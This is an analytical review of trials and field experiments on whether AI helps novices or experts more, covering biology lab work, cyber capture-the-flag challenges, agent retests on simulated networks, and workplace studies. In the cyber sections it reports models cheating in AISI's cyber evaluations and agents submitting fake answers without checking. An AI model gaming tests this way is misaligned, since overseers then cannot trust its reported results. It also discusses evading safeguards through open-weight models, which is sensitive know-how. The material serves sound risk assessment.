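*LLMs didn’t help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the trial measured the wrong group because experts would benefit first and their gains would matter more. Experts plausibly would benefit first from models like those of mid-2025, since they could catch the models' mistakes. In discussion of the post, one person objected that experts differ too much to provide a reliable baseline. Another replied that randomly assigning about 100 of them would probably balance the groups. That should work for estimating experts' average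 gain, but recruiting so many for weeks of laboratory work would be difficult.

Luca Righetti, a senior author on the novice trial, describes the practical obstacles in an article for METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. The trial cost $1.9 million and needed four people's full attention for more than a year, and AI companies released four new leading models while it was running. He would like trials about twice a year, to check whether the quicker written tests still predict anything useful, and he wants researchers to start piloting expert trials now. Teams of experts are harder to recruit than novices, and success is harder to define when the goal is new research instead of an established procedure. He also warns that trials may understate what AI could do outside them, because participants can be slow to learn to use it.

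A direct comparison of novices and experts would also have to avoid floor and ceiling effects, since more than 90% of Active Site's novices failed to complete the core sequence and experienced molecular biologists might nearly all complete it. Researchers could largely avoid this problem by recording how many steps people complete and how long they take. In Active Site's trial, these measures showed progress among novices who never finished, and they could also show experts finishing sooner.

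## Cyber trials, competitions and agent tests

Several computer security trials have tested both less skilled and more skilled people with and without AI, which biology trials have seldom done. The chatbots of 2024 and 2025 seem to have helped the less skilled people more, but rarely enough for them to complete a difficult attack. AI agents have since completed some of the same exercises with almost no human help, so the user's skill now matters much less, at least on practice systems.

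### RAND's trial of novices and technical people

In RAND's trial for the AI Security Institute (AISI), 157 participants below expert level attempted capture-the-flag challenges, which involve breaking into a practice system to find a hidden string of text. There were three main challenges, each simulating a complete attack, and participants had eight hours. Half could use leading chatbots of the time, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half had no AI. RAND analysed novices separately from "technical participants", some of whom had a background in cybersecurity.

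On the easiest challenge, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 points for technical participants. Among people who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. Almost nobody in either group completed the harder challenges, even with AI.

These figures only weakly suggest levelling, because most of the estimates were not statistically significant. If the two skill groups were the same size, each of the four groups compared had about 39 people. The standard error would then be roughly 10 points for the novices' 18-point gain and about 15 points for the 13-point difference between the two gains. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about four times in ten.

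The speeds are even harder to interpret because they cover only people who finished, and AI may have changed who finished. If AI helped some slower novices finish a challenge they would otherwise have abandoned, the comparison would understate how much it sped people up.

Scores on the harder challenges were too low in both groups to show which group gains more. With a chatbot from 2025, most people in each group still could not carry out a complex attack in a working day.

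AI helped novices most with the opening questions of each challenge. RAND calls this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue, rather than making them better at every stage. Technical participants may have gained less because they presumably needed less help to get started.

Onboarding may have little effect on how many novices complete a challenge. In a hypothetical challenge with five stages, a novice has a 50% chance of passing the first stage and a 60% chance of passing each later one, so 6% of novices finish. If AI raises the chance at the first stage to 90% and changes nothing else, 12% finish. If it instead adds only 20 percentage points at every stage, 29% finish. Onboarding could still matter outside a trial, because people who get past the start may keep trying for weeks. RAND advises companies to prepare for more persistent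 attackers.

Refusals also limited what people got from the models. Half of the participants with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-ups. The results therefore describe models with at least some safeguards, whereas the novices in Active Site's laboratory trial used models with their safety filters off. An attacker may be able to avoid a company's safeguards by using a model that anyone can download. In July 2026 AISI found that two leading models of this kind were only four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks.

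### Experts gained little in reverse engineering

Reverse engineering means working out what a program does without its original source code. Defenders use it to study malicious software, and attackers use it to look for weaknesses. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) tested 24 self-described experts, averaging six years of experience, and 24 self-described novices, averaging two. Each person analysed one program with AI and another without it, and the researchers randomised which program came with AI. Graders awarded up to 8 points for a written explanation of how the program worked.

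The main measure was the score divided by the minutes spent. Novices averaged about 0.04 points per minute without AI and 0.07 with it, an increase of about 98% based on the unrounded figures (p = 0.03). Experts averaged about 0.08, and their slight improvement with AI was not statistically significant. Basque and colleagues found no significant difference between novices with AI and experts, whether or not the experts had AI.

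This is the best evidence of levelling among the chatbot studies, but it does not establish that AI made novices as good as experts. With 24 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The gain was significant for novices and not for experts, but that does not prove that novices gained more. The measure can also reward quick but shallow answers. Someone who earns 2 points in 20 minutes has a higher rate than someone who earns 6 points in 75 minutes.

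The averages also do not show how widely the novices varied. Novices made up five of the ten people with the highest rates when using AI, and nine of the ten with the lowest. AI evidently brought some novices up to the standard of good experts and left others far behind. Previous experience with language models did not explain who did well.

Experts with AI spent less time on several standard pieces of code and more time on some custom-built ones, so their overall speed hardly changed. EURECOM, a French research institute involved in the study, suggests that checking AI's output and recovering from its errors often cancelled out the time saved.

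AI was least reliable at finding security weaknesses, the task that matters most to an attacker. Three people reported a nonexistent flaw because the AI had suggested it, and they spent more than three times the average time on that code. Heavier users of the AI's weakness-finding feature tended to understand the program less well, though they may have turned to it because they were already stuck. EURECOM's summary overstates the problem when it says that AI sent people after false leads in about 20% of sessions. The paper reports misunderstandings in 20 of 96 written explanations, and half of those 20 came from people working without AI.

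The models in this study, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. Participants also could not run the programs they were studying, which they would normally do, so AI's advantage might differ with a full set of tools.

An earlier trial by Meta had similar but much less certain results. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) reports on 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in offensive security and half technical staff from other fields, who served as the novices. Everyone spent an hour on one challenge without AI and then an hour on another with Llama 3. No novice completed a whole challenge. The novices did better with Llama 3, but that may be because they had already practiced for an hour.

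| Trial | Measure | Effect of AI on less skilled people | Effect of AI on more skilled people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CYBERSECEVAL 3* | Stages completed | 22% more | 6% fewer |
| Basque and colleagues | Understanding per minute | 98% higher | No significant change |
| RAND | Completion of the easiest challenge | 18 points higher | 5 points higher |

In all three trials, AI appeared to help less skilled people more. However, neither of Meta's results was statistically significant, and if AI helped both groups equally, all three trials would still favour the same group by chance one time in four. The less skilled people in the Meta and reverse-engineering studies had technical backgrounds, so their results may not apply to complete beginners.

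### The same challenges with an agent

In June 2026, Sperisen and colleagues reported that Claude Code, an AI agent that can write and run programs on a user's computer, solved every one of RAND's challenges in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The agent used Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The researchers included no meaningful knowledge of cybersecurity in their instructions and stepped in only when a program stopped responding.

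The researchers did not recruit novices for this retest. They already knew the challenges from running the original trial, and they could install and supervise an agent, which some people would find daunting. At least one run also had a head start because a model found and used progress that a different model had made on the same system, which would make the time and cost look too low. Even so, these advantages seem too small to explain why an agent could finish a challenge in less than an hour when almost nobody could finish it in eight.

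If novices and technical people could all run the agent this successfully, both groups' completion rates on the harder challenges would rise from almost zero to almost 100%. An uplift trial would then show a large gain for both groups and almost no difference between them. On the easiest challenge, any lead that technical people had would disappear. This fits the earlier prediction that AI would even out novices' and experts' performance on digital tasks once agents could finish them.

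When an agent does most of a task itself, measuring how much AI helps a novice is less informative, because the result is mostly the agent's own success rate. Trials still need to measure whether an expert can get an agent to do things that a novice using the same agent cannot. They could compare the agent alone, with a novice and with an expert, on tasks that the agent does not already complete every time.

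The retest both replaced a chatbot with an agent and used newer models. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about how much each change contributed. The study covered a 24-hour competition at William & Mary, an American university, with 17 newly written challenges. Human teams could use an assistant built on several Claude models from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers ran four agents on the same models.

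The best agent scored 4,900 of the 7,700 available points, which would have placed it second among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost about $95. The human teams had access to the same model, so a better model cannot explain why the agent outscored most of them. However, its score was the best of 12 combinations of agent and model, each of which had up to three attempts at every challenge.

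The model also mattered a great deal, since the same agent scored only 1,100 points with the weakest of the three. The change from chatbots to agents and the improvement in models therefore probably both contributed to RAND's retest results.

### What a skilled operator adds

The William & Mary competition also shows why people with a chatbot may do worse than an agent. Participants most often gave the chatbot a whole challenge with a brief instruction to solve it. When it suggested a command, they typically ran it and reported the result within 23 seconds, and they rejected fewer than 1% of its suggestions. Many participants were mainly passing messages between the chatbot and the computer, whereas an agent can run commands and read the results itself.

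Tang and colleagues surveyed 41 of the 95 competitors about their skills. The highest scorers knew a lot about both security and AI. Among people who knew little about security but had more experience with AI, 64% earned medium or high scores. Among people with little experience of either, 85% solved one challenge or none. Skill with AI may therefore have made up for some missing security knowledge.

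But only 22 of the 41 people had little security knowledge, so these percentages describe very small groups. Tang and colleagues measured AI experience by how many security challenges a person had already solved with AI. Someone with a high score had practised solving security problems as well as using AI, so the study cannot separate the two skills.

People with little AI experience also received 91% of the refusals in the competition's chat logs, but made up just over half of the participants. The agents did not have this problem, so Tang and colleagues attribute much of it to how people worded their requests. If the same was true in RAND's trial, refusals may have reduced novices' gains more than technical people's, and AI without safeguards would narrow the gap between them further. RAND did not report refusals by skill level in its main findings.

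Security knowledge mattered most on the harder challenges. The person who wrote the challenges reviewed a few chat logs and concluded that knowledgeable players steered the AI towards promising ideas and told it about details it could not see, while players without that knowledge followed bad ideas for a long time. One participant with no security experience still solved several challenges by asking the AI to explain unfamiliar concepts, and said afterwards that the hardest part was not knowing what to ask.

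Novices could use some of this expertise if someone wrote it down for the agent. *When Skills Don't Help* (Chacko and Islam, 2026) examined whether such written instructions improve agents' performance on offensive security tasks. In other kinds of work, they raise success rates by an average of 16.2 percentage points. In cybersecurity, the difference between agents with full instructions and agents with none was only 8.9 points and was not statistically significant (p = 0.71).

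This could mean that the instructions mostly repeat information the models already have, so an expert operator's general knowledge would add little. The evidence for this is weak, because a test too imprecise to distinguish 8.9 points from zero could also miss a useful gain. Written instructions also cannot replace an expert who watches an agent work and notices when it has gone wrong.

Anthropic reports that some of its engineers, who had no formal security training, asked Claude Mythos Preview to look for serious weaknesses in software overnight and had a complete, working attack program the next morning. These engineers know much more about computers than most people do, and Anthropic does not say how often such attempts failed. But the example involves real software, which suggests that agents' results are not confined to artificial challenges.

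Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) gives a reason to expect amplification in other cases. AI models work best on software that resembles their training data, such as popular browsers and operating systems. They are likely to be weaker on industrial controls, medical devices and the specialised systems that some banks use. An attacker who already understands one of these systems could supply the missing knowledge and use the model as a "force multiplier". This is a plausible account of where expertise would still matter, but nobody seems to have tested it in a trial. The advantage would go to people who know the target system well, even if they are not cybersecurity experts.

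### Hack The Box's competition

A much larger competition seems at first to show that experts gain most from AI. *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, by Hack The Box, which sells cybersecurity training, compares 120 AI-assisted teams with 958 human-only teams in the company's NeuroGrid competition of November 2025. The teams had 72 hours to attempt 36 challenges, and the AI-assisted teams used agents under human supervision.

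Elite teams gained the most on some measures but not on others. The table compares AI-assisted teams with human-only teams at the same level of the rankings. A dash marks a figure Hack The Box did not publish.

| Teams compared | Solve rate with AI, divided by rate without | Speed with AI, divided by speed without |
|---|---|---|
| All teams | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Top 25% | 2.84 | – |
| Top 10% | 2.3 | 2.9 |
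| Top 5% | 1.69 | 4.1 |

AI gave elite teams the largest advantage in speed but the smallest relative advantage in the number of challenges solved. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI-assisted team solved 32. According to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), lower-ranked teams with AI were 12.5% slower than comparable human teams, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops.

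Hack The Box calculated the overall solve-rate ratio of 3.2 by averaging the ratios for each challenge, which can give great weight to challenges that hardly any human team solved. For example, if 60% of AI-assisted teams and 50% of human teams solved one challenge, and 6% and 1% solved another, the average ratio would be 3.6, although the AI-assisted teams would have solved only 1.3 times as many challenges overall.

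Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the average solve rates were 27% with AI and 16% without it. Including teams that solved nothing would lower these to roughly 20% and 7%, about 13 points apart. The elite teams could have gained more than 13 points despite their smaller ratio. For example, if the top human teams solved 40% of the challenges, a ratio of 1.69 would mean a gain of about 28 points.

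The design of the comparison is a more serious problem. Teams chose whether to use AI and which tools, so AI-assisted teams may already have been more skilled or better equipped. Hack The Box also divided teams by their final rank, which depended partly on how well their AI worked. A team with mediocre security skills and an excellent agent could count as elite. The fast times at the top may therefore reflect fast agents and be weak evidence of how much AI helps the most skilled people. The top 5% of the 120 AI-assisted teams is also only six teams.

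Hack The Box concludes that companies should invest in training their staff in both security and AI, which is the service it sells. This commercial interest is a reason to rely more on its figures than on its interpretation of them. The company describes the competition as a controlled comparison, but without random assignment the competition cannot show that AI caused the differences.

### Six years of student competitions

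Carnegie Mellon University's CyLab runs picoCTF, a yearly online competition for students and other learners. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) compares its results from 2021 to 2026. In most of the earlier years, between 20% and 26% of active first-time participants solved at least one hard challenge, but in 2026 nearly half did. The share who solved three or more rose from 6% in 2021 to nearly a quarter in 2026.

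The score gap among the top 50 teams also disappeared. The winning team finished 5,150 points ahead of the fiftieth in 2021 and 1,500 ahead in 2025, and in 2026 all 50 teams solved everything. The apparent levelling is partly a ceiling effect.

The gap between the leading teams and the others did not close. The table shows the share of hard challenges solved by teams ranked sixth to fiftieth and by all teams.

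| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Teams ranked 6 to 50 | 81% | 100% |
| Whole field | About 6% | About 18% |
| Gap | About 75 points | About 82 points |
| Leading teams' rate divided by the field's | About 14 | About 6 |

The whole field's success rate tripled, so the gap between the field and the leading teams narrowed as a ratio. In percentage points the gap widened slightly, even though the leading teams could not score above 100%. Most participants failed most of the hard challenges in the same year that every leading team solved all of them. The leading teams may have had better AI tools, more skill in using them, more knowledge of security or more determination.

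Kearns and colleagues infer AI's influence from the speed and size of the change and from the lack of a better explanation; they did not observe who used it. They report that the challenges were about as hard as before. Leaked answers usually cause a late burst of solutions among weaker teams, but in 2026 the solutions came almost at once. The median time to the first solution of a hard challenge fell from about 40 minutes to five. AI is very likely the main cause, but the data cannot show how much any group gained from it.

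Before AI tools became widely available, 84% of people who returned for another year improved their position relative to the field. After 2023, only 41% did. Kearns and colleagues suggest that some people may have relied on AI without developing their own skills. Levelling could also explain the drop without any loss of skill, because a year of experience improves a person's ranking less if newcomers can do nearly as well with AI. The later group was also much larger and may have included less committed participants.

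Some participants in 2026 could not properly supervise the agents they used. Several told CyLab that their agents had found fake answers on outside websites and submitted them without checking. Kearns and colleagues treat this evidence as preliminary. A wrong answer does little harm in a competition, but the same lack of supervision could make a real operation fail or cause unintended damage.

### What undefended systems leave out

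Most of these tests use practice systems without active defences, which may hide some of the advantages of expertise. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports AISI's April 2026 tests, which included a simulated attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts. Opus 4.6, which had solved all of RAND's challenges, completed an average of 16 steps, so success on short challenges did not guarantee success in a longer operation. By May, AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview that completed both this simulation and another that the earlier version had failed.

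The simulated network had no active defenders and lacked defensive tools that real networks often have. The test also did not penalise the model for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI therefore could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended organisation.

Detection could widen the gap between novices and experts, as an invented example shows. Suppose a novice's agent succeeds in 30% of attempts and an expert's in 60%. If nobody is watching and each person makes ten independent attempts, the novice has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once and the expert almost 100%. Now suppose defenders notice some failed attempts and shut the attacker out. If they notice half of the novice's failures, the novice's chance falls to 46%. If the expert works more discreetly and they notice only a fifth of the failures, the expert's chance is still 88%, and the gap grows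 from 3 percentage points to 42.

Tests on undefended systems can therefore make operators look more equally skilled than they would be in a real attack. The size of this effect depends on whether experts are better at keeping an agent from being detected, which none of these studies tested. Agents might also learn to avoid detection without an expert's help. Defenders can use AI too, and Sperisen and colleagues point out that tests of attackers alone miss this benefit. They recommend tests with active defenders, although these cost more and their results depend on the defenders' skill.

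A solved challenge can also overstate an agent's ability if the agent found a shortcut. In July 2026, AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. Real attackers may take any route that works, but a shortcut that exists only because of the test's design would not help them elsewhere.

More recent tests partly answer the objection about weak defences. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both models broke into it without human help in every completed run, so they needed no skilled operator. The slightly older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, however, so a novice using the public versions might not get the same result.

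## Experiments in ordinary work

Experiments on AI in ordinary jobs are often much larger than those on hazardous tasks, and many compare stronger and weaker workers. AI has usually narrowed the performance gap between them, especially when it could do most of the task and left the worker little to decide. When workers had to judge which of the AI's suggestions to follow, stronger performers sometimes gained while weaker ones lost.

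### Customer service, writing and consulting

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024) studied 5,172 customer-support agents working for a company that sells business software. An assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-3 suggested replies, which the agents could send, edit or ignore. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average.

With AI, the least skilled fifth of agents resolved 36% more problems per hour, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant change. AI therefore narrowed the gap between them in both relative and absolute terms. New agents with AI went from resolving about 1.8 problems per hour to 2.5 in two months, while those without it took eight to ten months.

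The most skilled agents also resolved a slightly smaller share of their chats and received slightly lower satisfaction scores. The company trained the assistant on its best agents' conversations, so its suggestions could spread those agents' habits to everyone else but offered the best agents little that was new. Celis and colleagues set out to explain this study's results with their productivity-compression theorem.

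Managers decided when each agent got the assistant, so the study was not a full randomised trial, although a small randomised pilot found a similar average gain. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports much the same pattern in a large randomised experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. Customers' ratings rose for weaker agents and fell for the top fifth. More of the top agents' customers also came back within three days with the same problem, possibly because agents handling several chats at once spent longer away from each one when they used AI. The gap between weaker and stronger agents therefore narrowed partly because the best agents did worse, which in hazardous work would not make anyone more dangerous.

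Two experiments from 2023 found a similar pattern in better-paid work. Noy and Zhang gave writing tasks to 444 college-educated professionals. ChatGPT made them faster and improved their work, and those who had written less well without it gained more.

The other experiment tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, report that GPT-4 improved the quality of the consultants' work on product-development tasks by about 32%. According to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), consultants who scored in the bottom half on a preliminary test improved by 31%, and those in the top half by 11%.

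These two figures compare consultants' scores with AI to their own earlier scores without it. Some consultants scored in the bottom half through bad luck and would have done better on the next task even without AI, while some in the top half would have done worse, so the figures probably exaggerate how much AI narrowed the gap. The firm hires only about 1% of applicants, so even its weaker consultants are far from novices.

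Dell'Acqua and colleagues also designed a business case that GPT-4 would get wrong unless the user guided it. Details in the interview notes pointed to a different answer from the one the spreadsheet suggested. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants found the right answer, compared with 70.6% of those given GPT-4 alone and 60% of those given GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting. Graders who did not know the right answer found the AI-assisted recommendations more coherent and persuasive, even when they were wrong.

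### An experiment across education levels

People in the same job tend to have similar abilities, so workplace studies provide little evidence about wider gaps in ability. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, therefore ran an online experiment with 1,174 adults in Argentina. The less educated group had finished high school and completed less than half of a further degree, if any, while the more educated group had completed more than half.

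Cruces and colleagues sent participants an email from an imaginary boss about a struggling business, such as a cafeteria, with a report containing text, a chart and a table. Participants had to diagnose the problem and propose a solution, which required no specialist knowledge. The researchers randomly gave some of them an assistant based on GPT-4.1. Afterwards, all participants answered questions about the same case without AI.

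The scores in the table are in standard deviations, measured from the average of less educated people without AI.

| | Less educated | More educated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task score, no AI | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Task score, with AI | 1.24 | 1.38 | 0.14 |
| Found the cause, no AI | 49.5% | 64.7% | 15.2 points |
| Found the cause, with AI | 84.1% | 88.1% | 4.0 points |
| Follow-up score, never had AI | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
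| Follow-up score, had AI for the task | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.20 |

AI closed about three-quarters of the gap in task scores between more and less educated people, and the difference between the two groups' gains was highly significant. Less educated people with AI scored far above more educated people without it. This is some of the clearest evidence in any field that AI narrows performance gaps, because the experiment had all four groups (more and less educated, with and without AI) and few people scored near the top or bottom of the scale.

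The assistant did much of the task for users. It already had the report, so they did not have to describe the problem, and they sent it only about three messages on average. Of the people who used it, 64% pasted its full text into their answer. More educated users gave it more detailed instructions and were more likely to combine its text with their own, which may explain the small remaining gap. Cruces and colleagues did not compare these scores with those of the model working alone, so it is unclear whether the users' changes helped.

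The control group was not supposed to use the internet, so the gain is also not uplift in the usual sense. About 13% of that group seem to have used AI anyway, which would make the measured gain an underestimate. About a third of eligible people did not finish, but the dropout rate was similar with and without AI.

### Assisted performance and learning

The follow-up questions tested whether people had understood the case or had just submitted the model's answer. Among less educated people, those who had used AI scored 0.17 standard deviations higher than those who had not, about a seventh of the gain on the task itself. More educated people showed no significant change. Among people who had used AI, the gap in follow-up scores between more and less educated people was still significant.

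Effort seems to have mattered. Cruces and colleagues compared people who asked for AI's help with most parts of the task. While they had AI, those who spent longer on the task scored about as well as those who hurried. Without it, the slower workers scored 0.73 and the faster ones 0.07. The researchers did not assign people to work slowly or quickly, so the slower workers may simply have been more conscientious.

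The follow-up also came immediately and covered the same case, so it did not test whether participants could solve a new problem or would remember the lesson a week later. Cruces and colleagues therefore describe the gains as "carry over" rather than learning.

The customer-service study provides better evidence of lasting learning. When a technical fault made the assistant unavailable, agents who had used it still resolved problems faster than before they had it, especially if they had followed its suggestions closely. They had months of practice and could see how customers reacted to each reply. But in other experiments that Cruces and colleagues cite, including one on high-school mathematics, people who relied on AI to avoid effort later did worse without it.

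Computer system administrators interviewed for *Unanticipated Effects of Generative AI on Expertise Pathways and Performance Perception* (2026) described a similar risk. They said AI let less experienced staff attempt more advanced work but replaced some of the practice and mentoring that would have made them experts. One said AI might complete 60% to 70% of a task, but the remaining adjustments still took expertise.

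A person who needs to succeed only once may not care about learning if AI can help at every step. Learning matters more when the model can't do part of the work, such as handling cells in a laboratory, or when it refuses to help. A novice who pasted in its earlier answers could then be little better prepared than one who never used it.

### Business advice in Kenya

AI widened the gap between stronger and weaker small businesses in Kenya. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, a trial by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, gave about half of 640 entrepreneurs a GPT-4-based adviser on WhatsApp. The others received business-training guides. On average, the adviser had no significant effect on revenue and profit, but businesses that had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with it. Those that had been doing well may have done more than 15% better.

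Weaker and stronger entrepreneurs asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. According to Columbia Business School, where one of the researchers works, weaker entrepreneurs tended to follow generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or advertising more. These changes raised costs or reduced revenue without fixing the underlying problem. Stronger entrepreneurs more often chose advice that suited their business.

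Because the advice was similar, the trial seems to isolate the effect of judgment better than most. It also shows that a novice can do worse with AI than without it. The entrepreneurs reported their own revenue and profit over a few months, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the difference between the groups.

Amplification is not universal in business. The review *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026) cites a study in which AI encouraged people to start businesses, particularly people without management experience or advanced business education. It also describes creative tasks on which people with less expertise gained more. However, the Kenyan trial measured profit, which is a different outcome from starting a business or producing an idea.

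### Experienced programmers

The results for programmers conflict. Cruces and colleagues summarise three field experiments by Cui and others, in which 4,867 developers completed 26% more tasks with an AI coding assistant. Less experienced developers gained more. They also summarise a study by Daniotti and others of more than 160,000 developers, which found that most of the gains went to experienced developers and that those early in their careers benefited little.

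The field experiments are better evidence that AI caused the gains, because they randomised access to it. But the larger study may show how developers use AI when they choose their own tools and projects. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which used Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT to study programmers, suggests that one reason novices might benefit less is that they may take longer to find and correct the model's errors.

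AI can slow down experienced developers. In a trial that METR published in July 2025, 16 developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. AI tools from early 2025 made them 19% slower, although they believed afterwards that AI had made them 20% faster. The trial included no novices, so it does not show whether AI helps novices or experts more.

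The slowdown finding is now out of date. METR's February 2026 update, which tested newer tools, estimated that developers from the original trial were about 18% faster with AI and new recruits about 4% faster, though neither estimate ruled out a slowdown. METR considered these figures unreliable, and probably too low, because some developers avoided taking part or held back tasks they did not want to do without AI.

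### Outsiders doing specialists' work

*The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at the British financial company IG that tested how much knowledge of a field people need to match its specialists. Three groups of employees planned and wrote articles for the company's website. Web analysts did this work regularly, marketing specialists did related work, and technology specialists, such as programmers and data scientists, worked in an unrelated field.

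Rand (2026), in *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*, reports these average grades out of 5 for people with AI:

| Group | Number in the study | Planning | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 12 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 26 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technology specialists | 40 | 4.05 | 3.42 |

Without AI, the web analysts planned significantly better than the other two groups. With AI, all three groups planned about equally well, but the technology specialists still wrote worse articles.

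The technology specialists' editing seems to have been part of the problem. *Hitting the ‘GenAI wall’* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026) explains that these specialists cut the AI's text too short and removed marketing language whose purpose they did not recognise. One data scientist admitted that he had "added random stuff to make it more 'marketing'". The marketing specialists knew what a good article needed, so they could improve the AI's draft.

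Vendraminelli and colleagues use the term "GenAI wall" for the point at which AI can no longer make up for missing knowledge. But the technology specialists might have written better articles by leaving the AI's text alone, just as some novices in the written biology trials might have scored higher by copying the model's answers. In that case, with a better model and an instruction not to edit, AI would make up for more of the missing knowledge. The groups were also small, and only some of the 12 web analysts had AI, so the near-equal scores of analysts and marketing specialists do not prove that the two groups were equally good.

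### Members of the public with medical questions

A medical trial found a much larger difference between a model's ability and what people achieved with it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain written descriptions of patients and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some used one of three language models from 2024, and the others used whatever they would normally use at home.

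When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than the control group. They often left important details out of their questions. The models also suggested a mixture of right and wrong conditions, and people did not reliably choose the right ones.

In the Argentine experiment, unlike in this trial, the assistant already had the whole case. Someone with a real illness or a failed experiment has no complete written description to paste in and has to decide which details matter. A doctor would know what to mention, but this trial did not test doctors, so it does not show how much more they would have gained. Newer models may ask better questions and depend less on the user's first description.

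### What separates the results

AI's effect on the gap between novices and experts seems to depend on whether the model can do the task, whether the user can see its mistakes, and how much the user has to decide. The table gives a rough judgment of each experiment on these points.

| Experiment | Could the model do the task? | Could users see its mistakes? | What users had to decide | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
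| Customer service | Mostly | Often, from the customer's response | Whether to send a reply | Levelling |
| Business problem in Argentina | Mostly | Sometimes | Little | Levelling |
| Consulting case with a hidden clue | Not without guidance | Seldom | Whether to trust the analysis | Performance fell |
| Writing articles at IG | Mostly | Only with marketing knowledge | What to edit | Distant outsiders stayed behind |
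| Kenyan businesses | Partly | Only after acting on the advice | Which advice to follow | Amplification |
| Medical questions | Yes, given all the facts | Seldom | What to mention and what to believe | No gain over usual resources |

The medical trial shows that a capable model was not enough on its own. Many consultants accepted a wrong answer from GPT-4 in their own field, so professional experience did not guarantee that people would notice an error. AI most clearly narrowed the gap between less and more skilled users when they could accept most of the model's output and still do well.

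The need to choose seems to explain amplification best. Weaker entrepreneurs in Kenya received similar advice to stronger ones but still lost money. However, the experiments also differed in model, country and length of work, among other things, so comparing them can only suggest a cause. A direct test would give people of different skill levels the same task and vary how much of the decision the model made for them.

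People's impressions of how much AI helps them are an unreliable guide to who benefits. Researchers interviewed for *Orchestrating GenAI for Interdisciplinary Research* (2026), like several of the specialists who tested Claude Mythos Preview, found AI most helpful in the fields they knew least, where they were also least able to notice its mistakes.

### How far the results carry over to hazardous work

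Most of the studies in which AI helped weaker performers catch up involved smaller gaps than the one between a novice and an expert in hazardous work. The weakest customer-service agents already had the job, and the less educated adults in Argentina faced a problem that needed no specialist knowledge. The technology specialists at IG are a closer comparison because they were capable people working outside their field. AI helped them match that field's specialists at planning but not at writing. The novices in Active Site's trial likewise gained little from AI at the laboratory bench, although other novices had gained a great deal on written biology tests.

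A hazardous project is also likely to have many steps. The next table uses the share of people in Argentina who found the cause of the business problem to show what would happen if a project required ten equally difficult steps. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, that one failure ruins the project, and that AI helps equally with each step.

| | One step, no AI | One step, with AI | Ten steps, no AI | Ten steps, with AI |
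|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less educated | 49.5% | 84.1% | 0.1% | 18% |
| More educated | 64.7% | 88.1% | 1.3% | 28% |
| Gap | 15 points | 4 points | 1 point | 10 points |

AI narrows the gap between the more and less educated groups on one step but widens it, in percentage points, over ten. A study that finds a narrower gap on a short task therefore doesn't rule out a wider one on a long task. As a ratio, however, the more educated group's advantage over ten steps shrinks from about 15 times to 1.6 times. Both groups also go from almost certain failure to a substantial chance of success, which may matter more than the gap between them.

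Customer-service agents could try a suggestion, see the customer's response and do better in the next chat. Scarce materials or the risk of detection may leave an attacker only a few attempts, which favours people who can spot a bad suggestion before acting on it.

Someone planning an attack in secret also can't safely ask for the help that ordinary workers take for granted. A new customer-service agent can ask a colleague, and Columbia Business School's article mentions some evidence that human coaches help entrepreneurs use AI's advice. The customer-service assistant was also trained on a large record of successful conversations by the company's best agents. Models can learn a great deal from published science and software, but a comparable record of successful attacks using biological weapons is unlikely to exist.

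Refusals could widen the gap further. The assistants in these workplace experiments had little reason to refuse, but refusals in the cyber trials and competitions may have hindered less experienced users most.

Workplace experiments may also understate what a novice could do. Participants were ordinary employees or paid volunteers, many of whom spent less than an hour on the task. A determined novice could spend months on a project, use several models and compare their answers. Most of the experiments also tested chatbots instead of agents.

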